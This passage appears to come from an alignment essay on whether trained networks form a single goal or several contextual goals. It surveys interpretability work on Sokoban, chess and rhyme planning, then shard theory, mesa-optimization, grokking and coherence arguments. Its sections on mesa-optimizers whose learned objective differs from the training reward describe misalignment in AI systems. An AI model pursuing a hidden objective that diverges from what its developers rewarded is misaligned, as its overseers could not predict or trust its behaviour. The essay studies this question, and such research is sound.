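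If two good routes remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split. The slightly more active route increasingly suppresses the other and soon eliminates it. When the researchers deleted the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

They also measured how much the network relies on its stored plans. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation, which removes any information the channel had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first group is larger, but 37 path channels chosen at random still gave a drop of 41.3 per cent.

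The most impressive test used levels much larger than the 10×10 training grids. The network solved a 20×20 maze-like level with a dead end but failed when the researchers enlarged the level to 40×40, because the activity faded as the paths grew longer. When they multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's state by 1.2, it solved the larger level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and describes a version at 1.4 that got stuck in a loop.) A procedure that extends paths step by step would improve in this way once its signal was strong enough to reach the end, but it is hard to see how a collection of responses fitted to small levels could do so.

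Each extension kernel only passes activity between neighbouring squares, but together the kernels carry out a procedure that can be described briefly and works on levels of many shapes and sizes. This procedure is much closer to a unified algorithm than anything found in Othello-GPT. However, some of its generality comes from the designers' choice of a network that applies the same kernels at every square, so training did not have to merge a hundred versions of "extend the path to the right", one for each square, into a single rule.

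Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. In the main network, the competition between directions took its final form after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps and then only grew stronger. The researchers still have no clear interpretation for 21 channels and can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. They also saw it change its route after small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level.

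### Whether the planner has a separate objective

Researchers who study the Sokoban network have been unsure whether it searches, as a mesa-optimizer must. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, concluded with low confidence that it does not. They defined search as producing several plans, evaluating each and choosing the best, and they could not find any place where the network represented how good a plan was.

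In the 2025 study, the strength of activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it, walls lower it, and the network follows the stronger path. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its learned value differs from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter route should be worth more, but the path channels don't account for length. The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner.

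They tested this on a level with two routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7. When they started the network with both paths drawn except for the last two squares of each, it took the longer one. When they left three squares to draw on the longer path and two on the shorter, it took the shorter one. Someone who had watched the network play ordinary levels would have said that it preferred short routes, and would have predicted the first result wrongly.

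Calling this a "mesa-optimizer" still seems generous. The path channels hold the plan and its value in the same numbers, and the kernels that do the planning also produce the preference for whichever path joins up first, so removing that preference would change how the network plans. This matters because much of the worry about learned goals concerns a system that stays just as competent while pursuing a different goal, which is easiest to imagine if the goal is a separate part of the system.

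The part of the network that detects targets might be separate in this sense. To test this, a researcher could alter the kernels that put activity beside targets so that they responded to, say, the corners of the level instead. If the agent then pushed boxes into corners as skilfully as it had pushed them onto targets, the target detector would be serving as a replaceable objective. The reported interventions on the Sokoban network mostly change its plans, or how far they extend, without changing their goal. A later section describes attempts to redirect a network that navigates mazes.

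The closest Sokoban experiment comes from the earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, then changed the network's activity so that the probe predicted a different one. The agent acted accordingly in only 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for similar edits to the direction of a box. This might mean that the network has no separate record of which target comes next. But the probe for targets was much less accurate than the one for directions (an F1 of 0.54 against 0.86), so the researchers may have edited the wrong part of the network's activity.

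### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move, yet it plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what information it stores at a particular square.

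Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected hard ones. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. They then made a "corrupted" copy of each position by changing a single piece or square, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's. Such changes are likely to matter for tactical reasons several moves deep.

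Counting both players' turns, the third move in a puzzle is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. If Leela looks ahead, the square where that move will end should matter to its choice now. In layer 10, activation patching on this square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Even the most influential of the remaining squares, picked separately for each puzzle, gave an average reduction of only 0.55. (This comparison excludes the changed square and the square where the first move ends, both of which are bound to matter.)

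One of the network's 360 attention heads often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues blocked only the connection between those two squares, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. If the third move was a rook move, blocking the flow of information from its final square through the "rook heads" stopped the network from taking into account which squares a rook there would attack. Blocking heads in this way lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles.

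A probe also predicted the square of the third move correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on a network with random parameters. Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose its present one, at least in difficult tactical positions. They do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

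Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question with 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the square of one first move made the other more likely, as one would expect however the network chose its moves. But disrupting the square where one line's third move would end also tended to make the network favour the other line. The network therefore seems to consider where both lines lead. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

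The same study suggests that the network does not handle all puzzles the same way. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves end on the same square. The main head, which copies information from the third move to the first, matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. It is also especially important when checkmate is near, while another head plays a similar role in longer puzzles without a mate. In puzzles where all three moves end on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. However, the main head responds to the same pattern of captures whether it comes at the first, third or fifth move, so it is not tied to one point in the sequence.

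Leela thus seems to have reusable look-ahead components that it uses to different degrees in different kinds of position. Cruz could not say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and there may be no sharp line between them. For predicting what a network will do in an unfamiliar position, knowing which components the position would activate is more useful than knowing whether they count as planning.

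### Planning a few words ahead

Language models produce text one token at a time, but good text sometimes requires them to prepare for a later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model does this without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of the later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that suit the later one (backward planning). Showing that a probe can predict the later word doesn't establish either condition, because a model's output can be predictable without planning, as when a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

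The simplest test used sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can get "an" right only if it already represents the word that follows. The test covered five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The middle two were better, but only the largest produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

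In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that activate other features for saying "an". Switching off the planned-word features made correct answers with "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five fixed many wrong answers, even in the middle two models, which suggests that these models have the beginnings of the same mechanism. To test whether the planned-word features favour the token "an" directly, the researchers strengthened them while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through the intermediate features.

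Rhyme requires planning over a longer distance. Lindsey and colleagues earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", selects "rabbit" at the start of the next line and builds the line towards it. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the required sound at the end of the first line. Replacing these with features for another sound changed the rhyme in the larger models about 40 per cent of the time, so there is forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models mostly begin the second line without preparing for its end, then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line as they near the end. A feature for a particular word seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", in only a minority of couplets.

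Hanna and Ameisen describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities". The models use different circuits for different tasks, and they seem to first acquire the ones that are common or that most reduce their training loss. Planning had not become a single skill in these models, which is weak evidence against the idea that skills merge as models become more capable. The evidence is weak because the tasks are tiny and the largest model is modest in size. Ordinary language-model training may also do little to encourage planning. When a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may reward planning more.

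Later work on couplets gives a reason to distrust evidence from probes alone. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break between the two lines predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one word later. On the probe evidence alone, all three models appear to fix the rhyme before starting the second line.

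Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui copied the activity at the line break from a prompt with a different rhyme into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then ended in the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In every other model, including the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the copied activity had almost no effect. The information is present at the line break in those models, but they don't appear to use it there. Instead, they keep returning to the rhyming word itself while they write the second line.

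In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyming word to the line break. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attend most strongly to the word had almost none, but patching all five reproduced about 90 per cent of the full effect. These numbers are rough because the experiments used only five pairs of prompts. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but does not use the line break at all, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine how a model plans.

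### From plans to goals

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the network would be planning for. A Sokoban level shows its targets, a chess puzzle has one winning line, and a couplet has to rhyme. The researchers could therefore look for a future push, move or word inside the network and then change it to see what happened. A goal such as pleasing the last manager can't be tied to any one sentence in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backwards from a more general kind of action, by asking, for example, why a model refused a request or made a particular suggestion. A researcher would first have to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the action, perhaps by comparing cases where the model takes it with cases where it doesn't. They add that few researchers have tried this.

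Like the shared adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the Sokoban planner weakens the argument that many small parts mean many goals. But it also gives little support to the opposite view, because a planner can work toward whatever goal the situation supplies. The extension kernels in the Sokoban network build paths back from every target in the picture, and the same mechanism could in principle serve different goals at different times.

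Tracing many actions might show whether a network has a single objective or several contextual goals. Suppose a researcher traced several hundred suggestions by the network in charge of purchasing. If suggestions about invoices, suppliers and staff requests all led back to the same few features, and changing those features redirected all the suggestions, that would be evidence for a single objective. If each kind of suggestion led back to different features, and changing one set of features didn't affect the other kinds of suggestion, the network would more likely have several contextual goals, however well it planned for each of them.

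## The argument from many heuristics to many goals

Anyone who wants to use the findings on arithmetic and games to predict what a network will pursue needs a further argument. People who expect several goals rarely write theirs out in full, but a fair reconstruction has four steps:

1. Training strengthens any partial rule that helps in the situations the network meets.
2. So the network's competence ends up spread over many rules, each of which applies in some situations and not in others.
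3. The same training process shapes what the network steers towards.
4. So the network also has many learned goals, and each has influence mainly in situations like those that formed it.

Hardly anyone denies step 1. But those who expect consolidation think that training also favours general mechanisms, so they think step 2 describes a network partway through its development. The evidence on step 2 is mixed. Pythia-6.9B built up its arithmetic heuristics gradually and nothing replaced them, while the 28 adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B turned out to perform a single function.

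Step 3 is plausible for networks that learn from rewards by acting. It is less clear for the arithmetic models, which learned mostly by predicting text. A network that only predicts text never has to act to achieve an outcome, so its training may not give it much of a goal. The Sokoban network did learn from rewards, and its method was the most unified of those in the previous section. This fits poorly with the idea that learning from rewards produces piecemeal agents, although it is only one kind of network and its design helped unify its method.

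Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject step 4, because the same process may shape both skills and goals without giving them the same structure. Even some people who believe that networks consist entirely of heuristics draw the conclusion about goals only tentatively, and want to see evidence for it inside a network first.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the fullest version of the argument in a 2022 essay about human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose reward system activates when a friend smiles. Credit assignment then strengthens the earlier thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts will have more influence, called a shard, when the person is next in a similar situation.

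David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) follows the process from birth. A baby starts with built-in reward circuitry and a cortex whose computations are random. When the baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth, the sugar triggers the reward circuitry. This circuitry is too simple to identify the cause, so it might strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. One of these computations made the baby reach for a bright red disc in the middle of its view, and that computation will now respond more readily to red discs. If crying later brings a lollipop within reach, the next reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two join into a larger shard that works in more situations. Rewards also strengthen twitches that happened at the right time, but these don't keep gaining strength because they don't reliably lead to lollipops.

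In a simplified form, the rule is:

change in strength = learning rate × reward × activity

Reward does not strengthen a computation that was inactive in the period before it, so it can only strengthen a shard in contexts that activate that shard. The rule also explains why a shard's target can differ from the reward, as when the reward circuitry responds to sugar on the tongue and the shard to a red disc. Pope makes a similar point about language models in a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. He says GPT-4 was trained to minimise its errors in predicting text, but that doing so is not normally one of whatever goals it has.

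In a more developed agent, shards influence a planner instead of controlling movements directly. Shard theorists call this bidding. When a child's juice shard is active, it bids for plans that lead to juice according to the child's model of the world. It does so by whatever means worked in the past, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind at the right moment. The shard doesn't need to plan anything itself. Pope's account of values suggests that such influences could affect which plans occur to a person, since someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters and not of an explosion that throws her clear. They could also affect how the person compares those plans.

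Udell makes different predictions about simple and clever agents. A simple agent should acquire many proxies for reward. Any pattern that it can represent and that reliably came with extra reward in training should gain some influence. This prediction distinguishes shard theory from the view that an agent learns one proxy more or less at random, and from the view that it always pursues reward itself.

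In a clever agent, the larger shards should start to anticipate one another. Udell describes a student who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a place at a prestigious law school, although the career would serve their other aims. The school would repeatedly reward the egotistical shard, so the other shards reject it while they still have enough influence. Shards that bargain less successfully could produce a drinker who alternates between bingeing and carefully avoiding bars. Most of the drinker's shards oppose drinking, but the sight of alcohol activates one that can overpower them. An agent with a single fixed set of trade-offs would have no such reason to avoid the sight of a bar.

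These examples are about people, and shard theory has trouble even with them. Twin studies suggest that genes explain part of the variation in political attitudes, which some critics consider hard to reconcile with values that each person learns from rewards. Defenders answer that mathematical ability is also heritable, although evolution had little opportunity to build in mathematics. Genes could affect how fast a part of the brain learns, or how its neurons first connect, without specifying what it learns. This answer makes heritability compatible with shard theory but doesn't show that the theory is true. Udell also objects that people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment, even though the reward circuitry that assigns credit is supposed to stay as crude as it was at birth. He thinks the research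 programme will probably fail, but argues that its rivals have little support either.

### Whether any policy consists of shards

Critics object that one can divide almost any agent's policy into fragments. For example, an observer could describe a chess player that finds the best move in every position by exhaustive search as a huge collection of rules, each giving the move for one position. All of these rules are "contextually activated", but the player has only one goal. So the fact that an agent's behaviour has parts tied to contexts is not evidence for shard theory over its rivals.

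Shard theory's distinctive claim is that the parts have different goals. A child has one shard for juice and another for ice cream, not just one habit for reaching and another for asking. But the theory doesn't define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a network. It also doesn't specify how strong each shard's bid is or how the planner combines the bids. Without these details, a defender could explain any action afterwards by supposing that a suitable shard was active.

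Defenders of shard theory reply that the training history limits which shards they can suppose. In experiments on obedience, an authoritative man in a lab coat could get people to follow cruel orders, but showing them a dog or a bright blue painting would not have worked. Shard theory's explanation is that people have often been rewarded for deferring to doctors and teachers. If people became unusually obedient around dogs, that would be evidence against the theory.

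This reply shows that the theory rules something out, but a theory that posits a single goal could rule out the same thing. People might obey experts rather than dogs because experts usually know what they are doing. A better test would separate past reward from present usefulness. Suppose a school rewarded children for obeying adults in green hats, and the children later learned that the hats meant nothing. If they still deferred to strangers in green hats as adults, even when doing so was bad for them, past reward would explain it better than usefulness. The equivalent experiment is much easier with networks, because researchers can choose the whole training history.

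### An agent with two drives

A toy agent helps clarify what it would mean for goals to depend on context. The agent lives in two rooms and has one drive towards outcome X and another towards outcome Y. In each room, it picks whichever outcome it values more.

| Room | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | X |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | Y |

Rewards could have produced these values. If each reward adds 0.1 to the drive that led to it, only in the room where the reward occurred, then 20 rewards for X and 10 for Y in the red room give values of 2 and 1. In the blue room, 10 rewards for X and 20 for Y give values of 1 and 2.

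The agent chooses between X and Y in both rooms, but its choice reverses. No single ranking of the two outcomes can describe this, because the agent's utility function u would need u(X) > u(Y) to account for the choice in the red room and u(Y) > u(X) to account for the choice in the blue room.

A ranking does exist if each outcome includes the room where it happens:

u(X, red) = 2, u(Y, red) = 1, u(X, blue) = 1, u(Y, blue) = 2

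But this fit is trivial, because some set of numbers would fit whatever the agent chose, even if it had tossed a coin once for each room and stuck to the result. The numbers also can't be compared between rooms. Multiplying both blue values by ten wouldn't change the agent's choices in either room, so we can't use those choices to predict which room it would enter if it could pick.

The two drives become more informative if their strengths depend on features of the rooms. Suppose a new room shares 70 per cent of its features with the red room and 30 per cent with the blue one, and the strengths mix in the same proportions:

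value of X = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7

value of Y = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3

The agent should pick X here and switch to Y once a room is more than half blue. The ranking of outcomes and rooms has no entry for a new room, so it gives no prediction for one. Shard theory needs predictions that can turn out wrong, such as the two about X and Y, to answer the objection about fragments.

Two drives don't always produce a conflict like this. If X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1 in every room, and the agent can collect x units of one and y of the other, its total value is

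U = 2x + y

The agent will then give up as many as two units of Y for one of X wherever it is. A researcher might find the two drives in separate circuits and be able to switch off one without affecting the other, but together they form one utility function. For the original agent, one unit of X is worth two units of Y in the red room and half a unit of Y in the blue room. The original agent lacks a single set of trade-offs because its weights change between rooms, not because it has two drives. The next section discusses whether others could exploit an agent like this and whether it would remove the conflict on reflection.

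Udell accepts that shards can come close to the case with constant weights. He treats each shard as one term in a utility function that is too large for the agent to represent whole. In the limit of perfect bargaining, the shards' combined pursuits would resemble maximising one blended function. This would require the bargain to hold in every context, including those that activate only one shard. So shard theory allows for an agent to end up coherent, and its supporters disagree with the other side mainly about how often and how completely this will happen.

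The result also depends on how the agent combines its drives. Suppose three drives with fixed preferences settle every choice by majority vote. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. The first and third drives choose A over B, the first and second choose B over C, and the second and third choose C over A. The agent's preferences are therefore circular, and no utility function can represent them, even though its drives never change and the room has no effect. Shard theory doesn't specify how bids are combined, so it doesn't determine whether constant drives would add up to one goal.

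A reversal also doesn't always show that an agent has several goals. If X is an umbrella, Y is a pair of sunglasses, and the blue room has a leaking roof while the other room has bright sunlight, an agent that only wants to be comfortable will choose differently in the two rooms. One short rule generates all four numbers in its ranking of outcomes and rooms, so the ranking is no longer trivial. This is similar to the question of whether a short description could generate Othello-GPT's many rules.

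### Many means to one end

Chess programs are a counterexample to step 4. A traditional chess engine scores positions by adding up many hand-written terms, sometimes hundreds. Some count pieces, while others concern pawns, open lines or the safety of the king. The weights often change during a game. While the queens are on the board, the scoring favours a king in the corner, but once few pieces remain, it favours a king in the centre. An observer who treated "king in the corner" and "king in the centre" as outcomes would see the same reversal as in the toy agent.

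The engine still plays only to win. It gives up its queen, the piece worth most in its scoring, if its search finds a forced checkmate that requires the sacrifice. It uses the many terms in its scoring to estimate which positions lead to a win. A system can therefore have a single goal even if it uses many heuristics and weights them differently depending on context.

But the engine's programmers wrote its goal in by hand, by making checkmate outrank everything else, and nothing guarantees that a trained network will have such a goal. Suppose the engine had no search and no special treatment of checkmate, and chose the move with the best immediate score. It would still play reasonable chess in most positions, but it would probably keep its queen even when sacrificing it would win the game. Nothing in this version could overrule the scoring terms for the sake of winning, so they would no longer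 work as means to that goal. A network that consists only of heuristics could be like either version of the engine. The counterexample shows that step 4 doesn't follow from the other steps, but it doesn't make a single goal likely.

One can test whether an influence is a means by breaking its connection with the supposed end. Suppose the purchasing network favours low prices, and its operator shows it that late deliveries from the cheapest supplier cost more than the company saves. If the network switches supplier in response, low prices were probably a means to low total costs. If it keeps choosing the cheapest supplier, it may pursue low prices for their own sake, or the choice may be a habit that serves no goal. The operator could distinguish these possibilities by removing that supplier from the list. A habit of choosing that supplier would no longer be triggered, while a goal of paying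 low prices would lead the network to try other methods, such as asking for discounts or ordering in bulk.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Pope a similar question. Filan pointed out that people often think of a plan because they have followed it before or because it is easy, which doesn't seem to have much to do with their values. He asked whether there was a structural difference between these influences and the influence of values. Pope said there was, "sort of", and that it came mostly from what other people endorse in us and what we endorse in ourselves. For example, a programmer who is better at Python than JavaScript wouldn't mind a pill that reversed this by improving their JavaScript, but most people want to remain good people.

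This works fairly well for people but is hard to apply to a network, since a researcher would first have to learn what the network endorses. Asking the network is unreliable. Pope says that ChatGPT is often completely wrong about how it thinks, although he counts its answers as some evidence. It is also unclear what does the endorsing. If it is just the other shards, whether an influence counts as a value or a habit depends on which shards happen to be strongest.

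### One planner and many ends

A single algorithm doesn't imply a single goal either, as the Sokoban planner suggested. A courier uses the same map, vehicle and driving skills to reach whatever address is on the next parcel. The purchasing network could likewise have a single planner, with an invoice supplying the target "pay the lowest price" and a message from a manager supplying "do what the manager asked". The network would then have two contextual goals, even if one short algorithm produced all its plans.

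Shard theory describes agents much like this, with several shards that bid to one planner. Udell says that the shards may also share a single model of the world, if they all use the same internal detectors for things like lollipops, or may each have their own. If they share one, nearly all of the agent's competence could be unified while its goals remained plural. The theory therefore doesn't require skills to be bags of heuristics, and whether a network has merged its methods of addition is only weak evidence for or against it.

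One might object that the courier has only one goal, delivering parcels, and that the addresses are just the forms this goal takes on different trips. In the same way, a person who wants to win will aim for checkmate in chess and try to score in football. Some commentators on shard theory would call "winning" the goal here. Others argue that whatever turns situations into goals is not itself a goal, just as a search method is not a plan. The disagreement is partly about words, but the two descriptions can lead to different predictions.

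The difference shows when the target is missing or unclear. If the label falls off a parcel, a courier whose goal is to deliver parcels will try to find the address, while a machine that drives to whatever address it reads will stay where it is. Similarly, if a manager's message is garbled, a purchasing network with the general goal of doing what managers want has a reason to ask what the manager meant. A network whose goal depends on reading a clear request has no such reason, and might go back to looking for low prices. Someone who had only seen the network handle clear messages could not tell which kind it was.

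### Evidence that would support the step to goals

Udell sets a demanding standard for shard theory: it should let researchers predict an agent's specific learned values in advance from how the agent was rewarded. To apply this standard to the two rooms, researchers could train several agents on the same tasks with equal total rewards, but vary which outcome was rewarded more often in which room. Before testing, they would write down what each agent should choose in rooms that mix red and blue features. If the choices changed with the mixture, and agents with different histories switched from X to Y at different points, that would be good evidence for contextual goals. If every agent kept to one exchange rate between X and Y in all the rooms, that would be evidence against them.

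The researchers would also have to rule out differences in skill and belief. An agent might choose Y in the blue room only because it never learned how to reach X there. To check this, they could remove Y from the blue room and see whether the agent reached X as efficiently as in the red room. They would then need to check that the blue room didn't make Y more useful for some further purpose, as the leaking roof made the umbrella more useful.

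The researchers could intervene inside the network to get evidence that behaviour alone can't provide. They would look for a component like the Sokoban network's target detector, one they could alter to change what the agent pursues without making it less skilful. If weakening it in the red room made the agent head for Y instead of X, by equally efficient routes, they could weaken it in the blue room to see whether it affects what the agent pursues there too.

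Even if all these results favoured contextual goals, they would describe the agent at only one stage of its training. The researchers would need to repeat the tests after training it in many more rooms, including some where X and Y conflict in new ways. If the point where it switched from X to Y still depended on its early rewards, its contextual goals would have survived some pressure towards generality. If the switch gradually disappeared and the agent came to use one exchange rate between X and Y, its contextual goals would have been temporary, as those who expect consolidation predict.

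## Arguments that general capability consolidates goals

Three pressures could remove the switch between X and Y during further training. Training might favour networks with a short description, other agents might exploit a network whose choices conflict, or the network might detect the conflict and resolve it. These pressures are independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Compression

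A table that lists the right action for every situation grows with the number of situations, while a procedure for working out the right action stays the same length. Training generally favours simple solutions. Developers may penalise large parameters, for example, and a network of limited size has room for only so many rules. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of a 2019 work by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argues that training will therefore sometimes favour a network that searches for the right action.

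They use a maze as their example, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a maze has 10,000 forks with two ways to go at each. Storing the route takes 10,000 bits, one per fork. If a program that can search any maze takes 5,000 bits, it is shorter than the stored route even when training uses only this one maze. Storing the routes for a thousand such mazes takes 10 million bits, while the program still takes 5,000.

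Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument about where the work of finding good actions should happen. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of those bits. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, but the network can apply its own search entirely to the situation it is in. The total for each situation is

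(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, so x is at most 20. With 10 kinds of situation, the total is 100 without search and 20 with maximum search, so tuned rules do better. With 100 kinds, the totals are 10 and 20, so search does better. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this is a toy model with several questionable assumptions.

They also describe conditions that favour heuristics. If developers keep a system's tasks narrow, rules prepared in advance will usually fit. A penalty on running time also favours rules, because applying a rule is faster than searching. Training may also have difficulty producing search, since it improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless. A network that can't save intermediate results also has less opportunity to search, which fits the contrast between Othello-GPT, with its 8 layers,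 and the Sokoban network, which carries its state from one move to the next.

This argument is much weaker for goals than for skills. It explains why one search procedure might replace many rules, but that procedure could serve several objectives. If the search program takes 5,000 bits and each objective takes 100, a network with ten contextual objectives needs about 6,000 bits. Merging them into one objective saves 900 bits, or 15 per cent, whereas replacing the stored routes for a thousand mazes saved almost all the storage. A 15 per cent saving might not justify even a small loss of reward, which could easily occur if each objective suited its own context better than the merged one did.

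### Grokking

Researchers have watched a network replace stored answers with an algorithm in at least one kind of task. In grokking, a network improves on new questions long after it has learned to answer its training questions correctly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens during grokking in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the possible questions. It soon memorised those answers but failed on the rest. After roughly ten thousand passes through the training questions, it could answer nearly all the others too. By then it was using trigonometry to add positions on circles, a method later called the Clock.

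The algorithm grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on new questions jumped when training removed those answers. In these experiments, grokking depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking a network's parameters even when the network has no errors left to correct. Later experiments with other set-ups produced grokking without this penalty.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed an explanation based on efficiency. Memorising needs larger parameters for every extra training question, but the algorithm doesn't, so the algorithm should be more efficient above some critical number of questions. They predicted from this that grokking could be reversed, and confirmed it. When they took a network that had already grokked and trained it further on a much smaller set of questions, it returned to memorising and did badly on new ones.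 If goals consolidate for the same reason, a long period of narrow training could separate them again.

Grokking is a weaker precedent for replacing bags of heuristics. In grokking, the algorithm replaced memorised answers, which are useless for new questions. Heuristics already work on many new questions, so there may be less to gain from replacing them. Nothing replaced the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B during the part of its training that Nikankin and colleagues examined. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same adding neurons for sums and calendar questions, which shows that a large model can end up with a general mechanism, but not that this mechanism replaced anything.

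Later work extends grokking to simple reasoning. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that required combining two facts. The networks learned to combine facts only when training continued long after they had fit the training examples. They could then compare facts that had appeared only separately in training, but still could not chain them together.

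None of these experiments involved goals. Goals could grok only if a short rule accounted for the various things that training rewards. In the remainder task, every answer follows from one rule, so a network that finds the rule can drop its stored answers and still answer correctly. Random labels follow no such rule. The rewards for a purchasing network might follow from one rule, such as "minimise total costs", or they might reflect the preferences of twenty managers who disagree.

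### Money pumps

An agent whose choices conflict can lose money to anyone who notices the conflict. The agent with two drives values X at 2 and Y at 1 in the red room, and the reverse in the blue room. Suppose it values money equally in both rooms, and a trader meets it in each room and charges 0.5 to swap one item for the other. The agent starts in the red room with Y.

| Room | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Gain by its values in that room | Total paid |
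|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Y and 0.5 | X | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue | X and 0.5 | Y | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

The agent returns to the red room with the same goods but 1 unit poorer. Each swap seems worthwhile when the agent makes it, but after ten rounds it has lost 10 units. Philosophers call this a money pump. Thane Ruthenis points out in *Value Formation* that such an agent would also work against its past and future selves, so it could waste resources even without a trader. Since a more capable agent should avoid such losses, many people have concluded that sufficiently capable agents will act as if they were maximising one utility function.

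However, the agent can escape this pump by thinking ahead. Suppose it knows about both offers while in the red room. If it buys X, it will pay to get Y back in the blue room and end up with Y and 1 unit less, which is worth 0 by its present values. If it refuses, it will keep Y, which is worth 1. It therefore refuses, and both drives stay unchanged.

Whether the agent loses anything also depends on when it uses the goods. If it uses X in the red room and Y in the blue room, each time it pays 0.5 for a good worth 1 more to it than the one it gives up, like a person who pays to exchange sunglasses for an umbrella before entering a room with a leaking roof. So an observer has to know what the agent cares about before calling it exploited.

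In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah takes this further, with a formula for the trivial kind of utility function that fits any behaviour:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does earns the maximum utility, even if it pays the trader repeatedly. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without steering towards any particular outcome in the world. Shah objects only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. He treats whether people will choose to build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

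Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still pressure toward such behavior. Training is one plausible source of this pressure. If a developer rewards the purchasing network for the money left at the end of the year, training will penalise circular swaps, even though some utility function would approve of them. But this pressure comes from the choice to reward a later outcome. A developer who rewarded the network separately for each invoice and each satisfied manager would put much less pressure on it to make its choices consistent.

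In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite proves that agents must maximise expected utility (utility averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) or else choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't cover whether agents that violate the axioms can be exploited. The Complete Class Theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes two of the axioms from the start.

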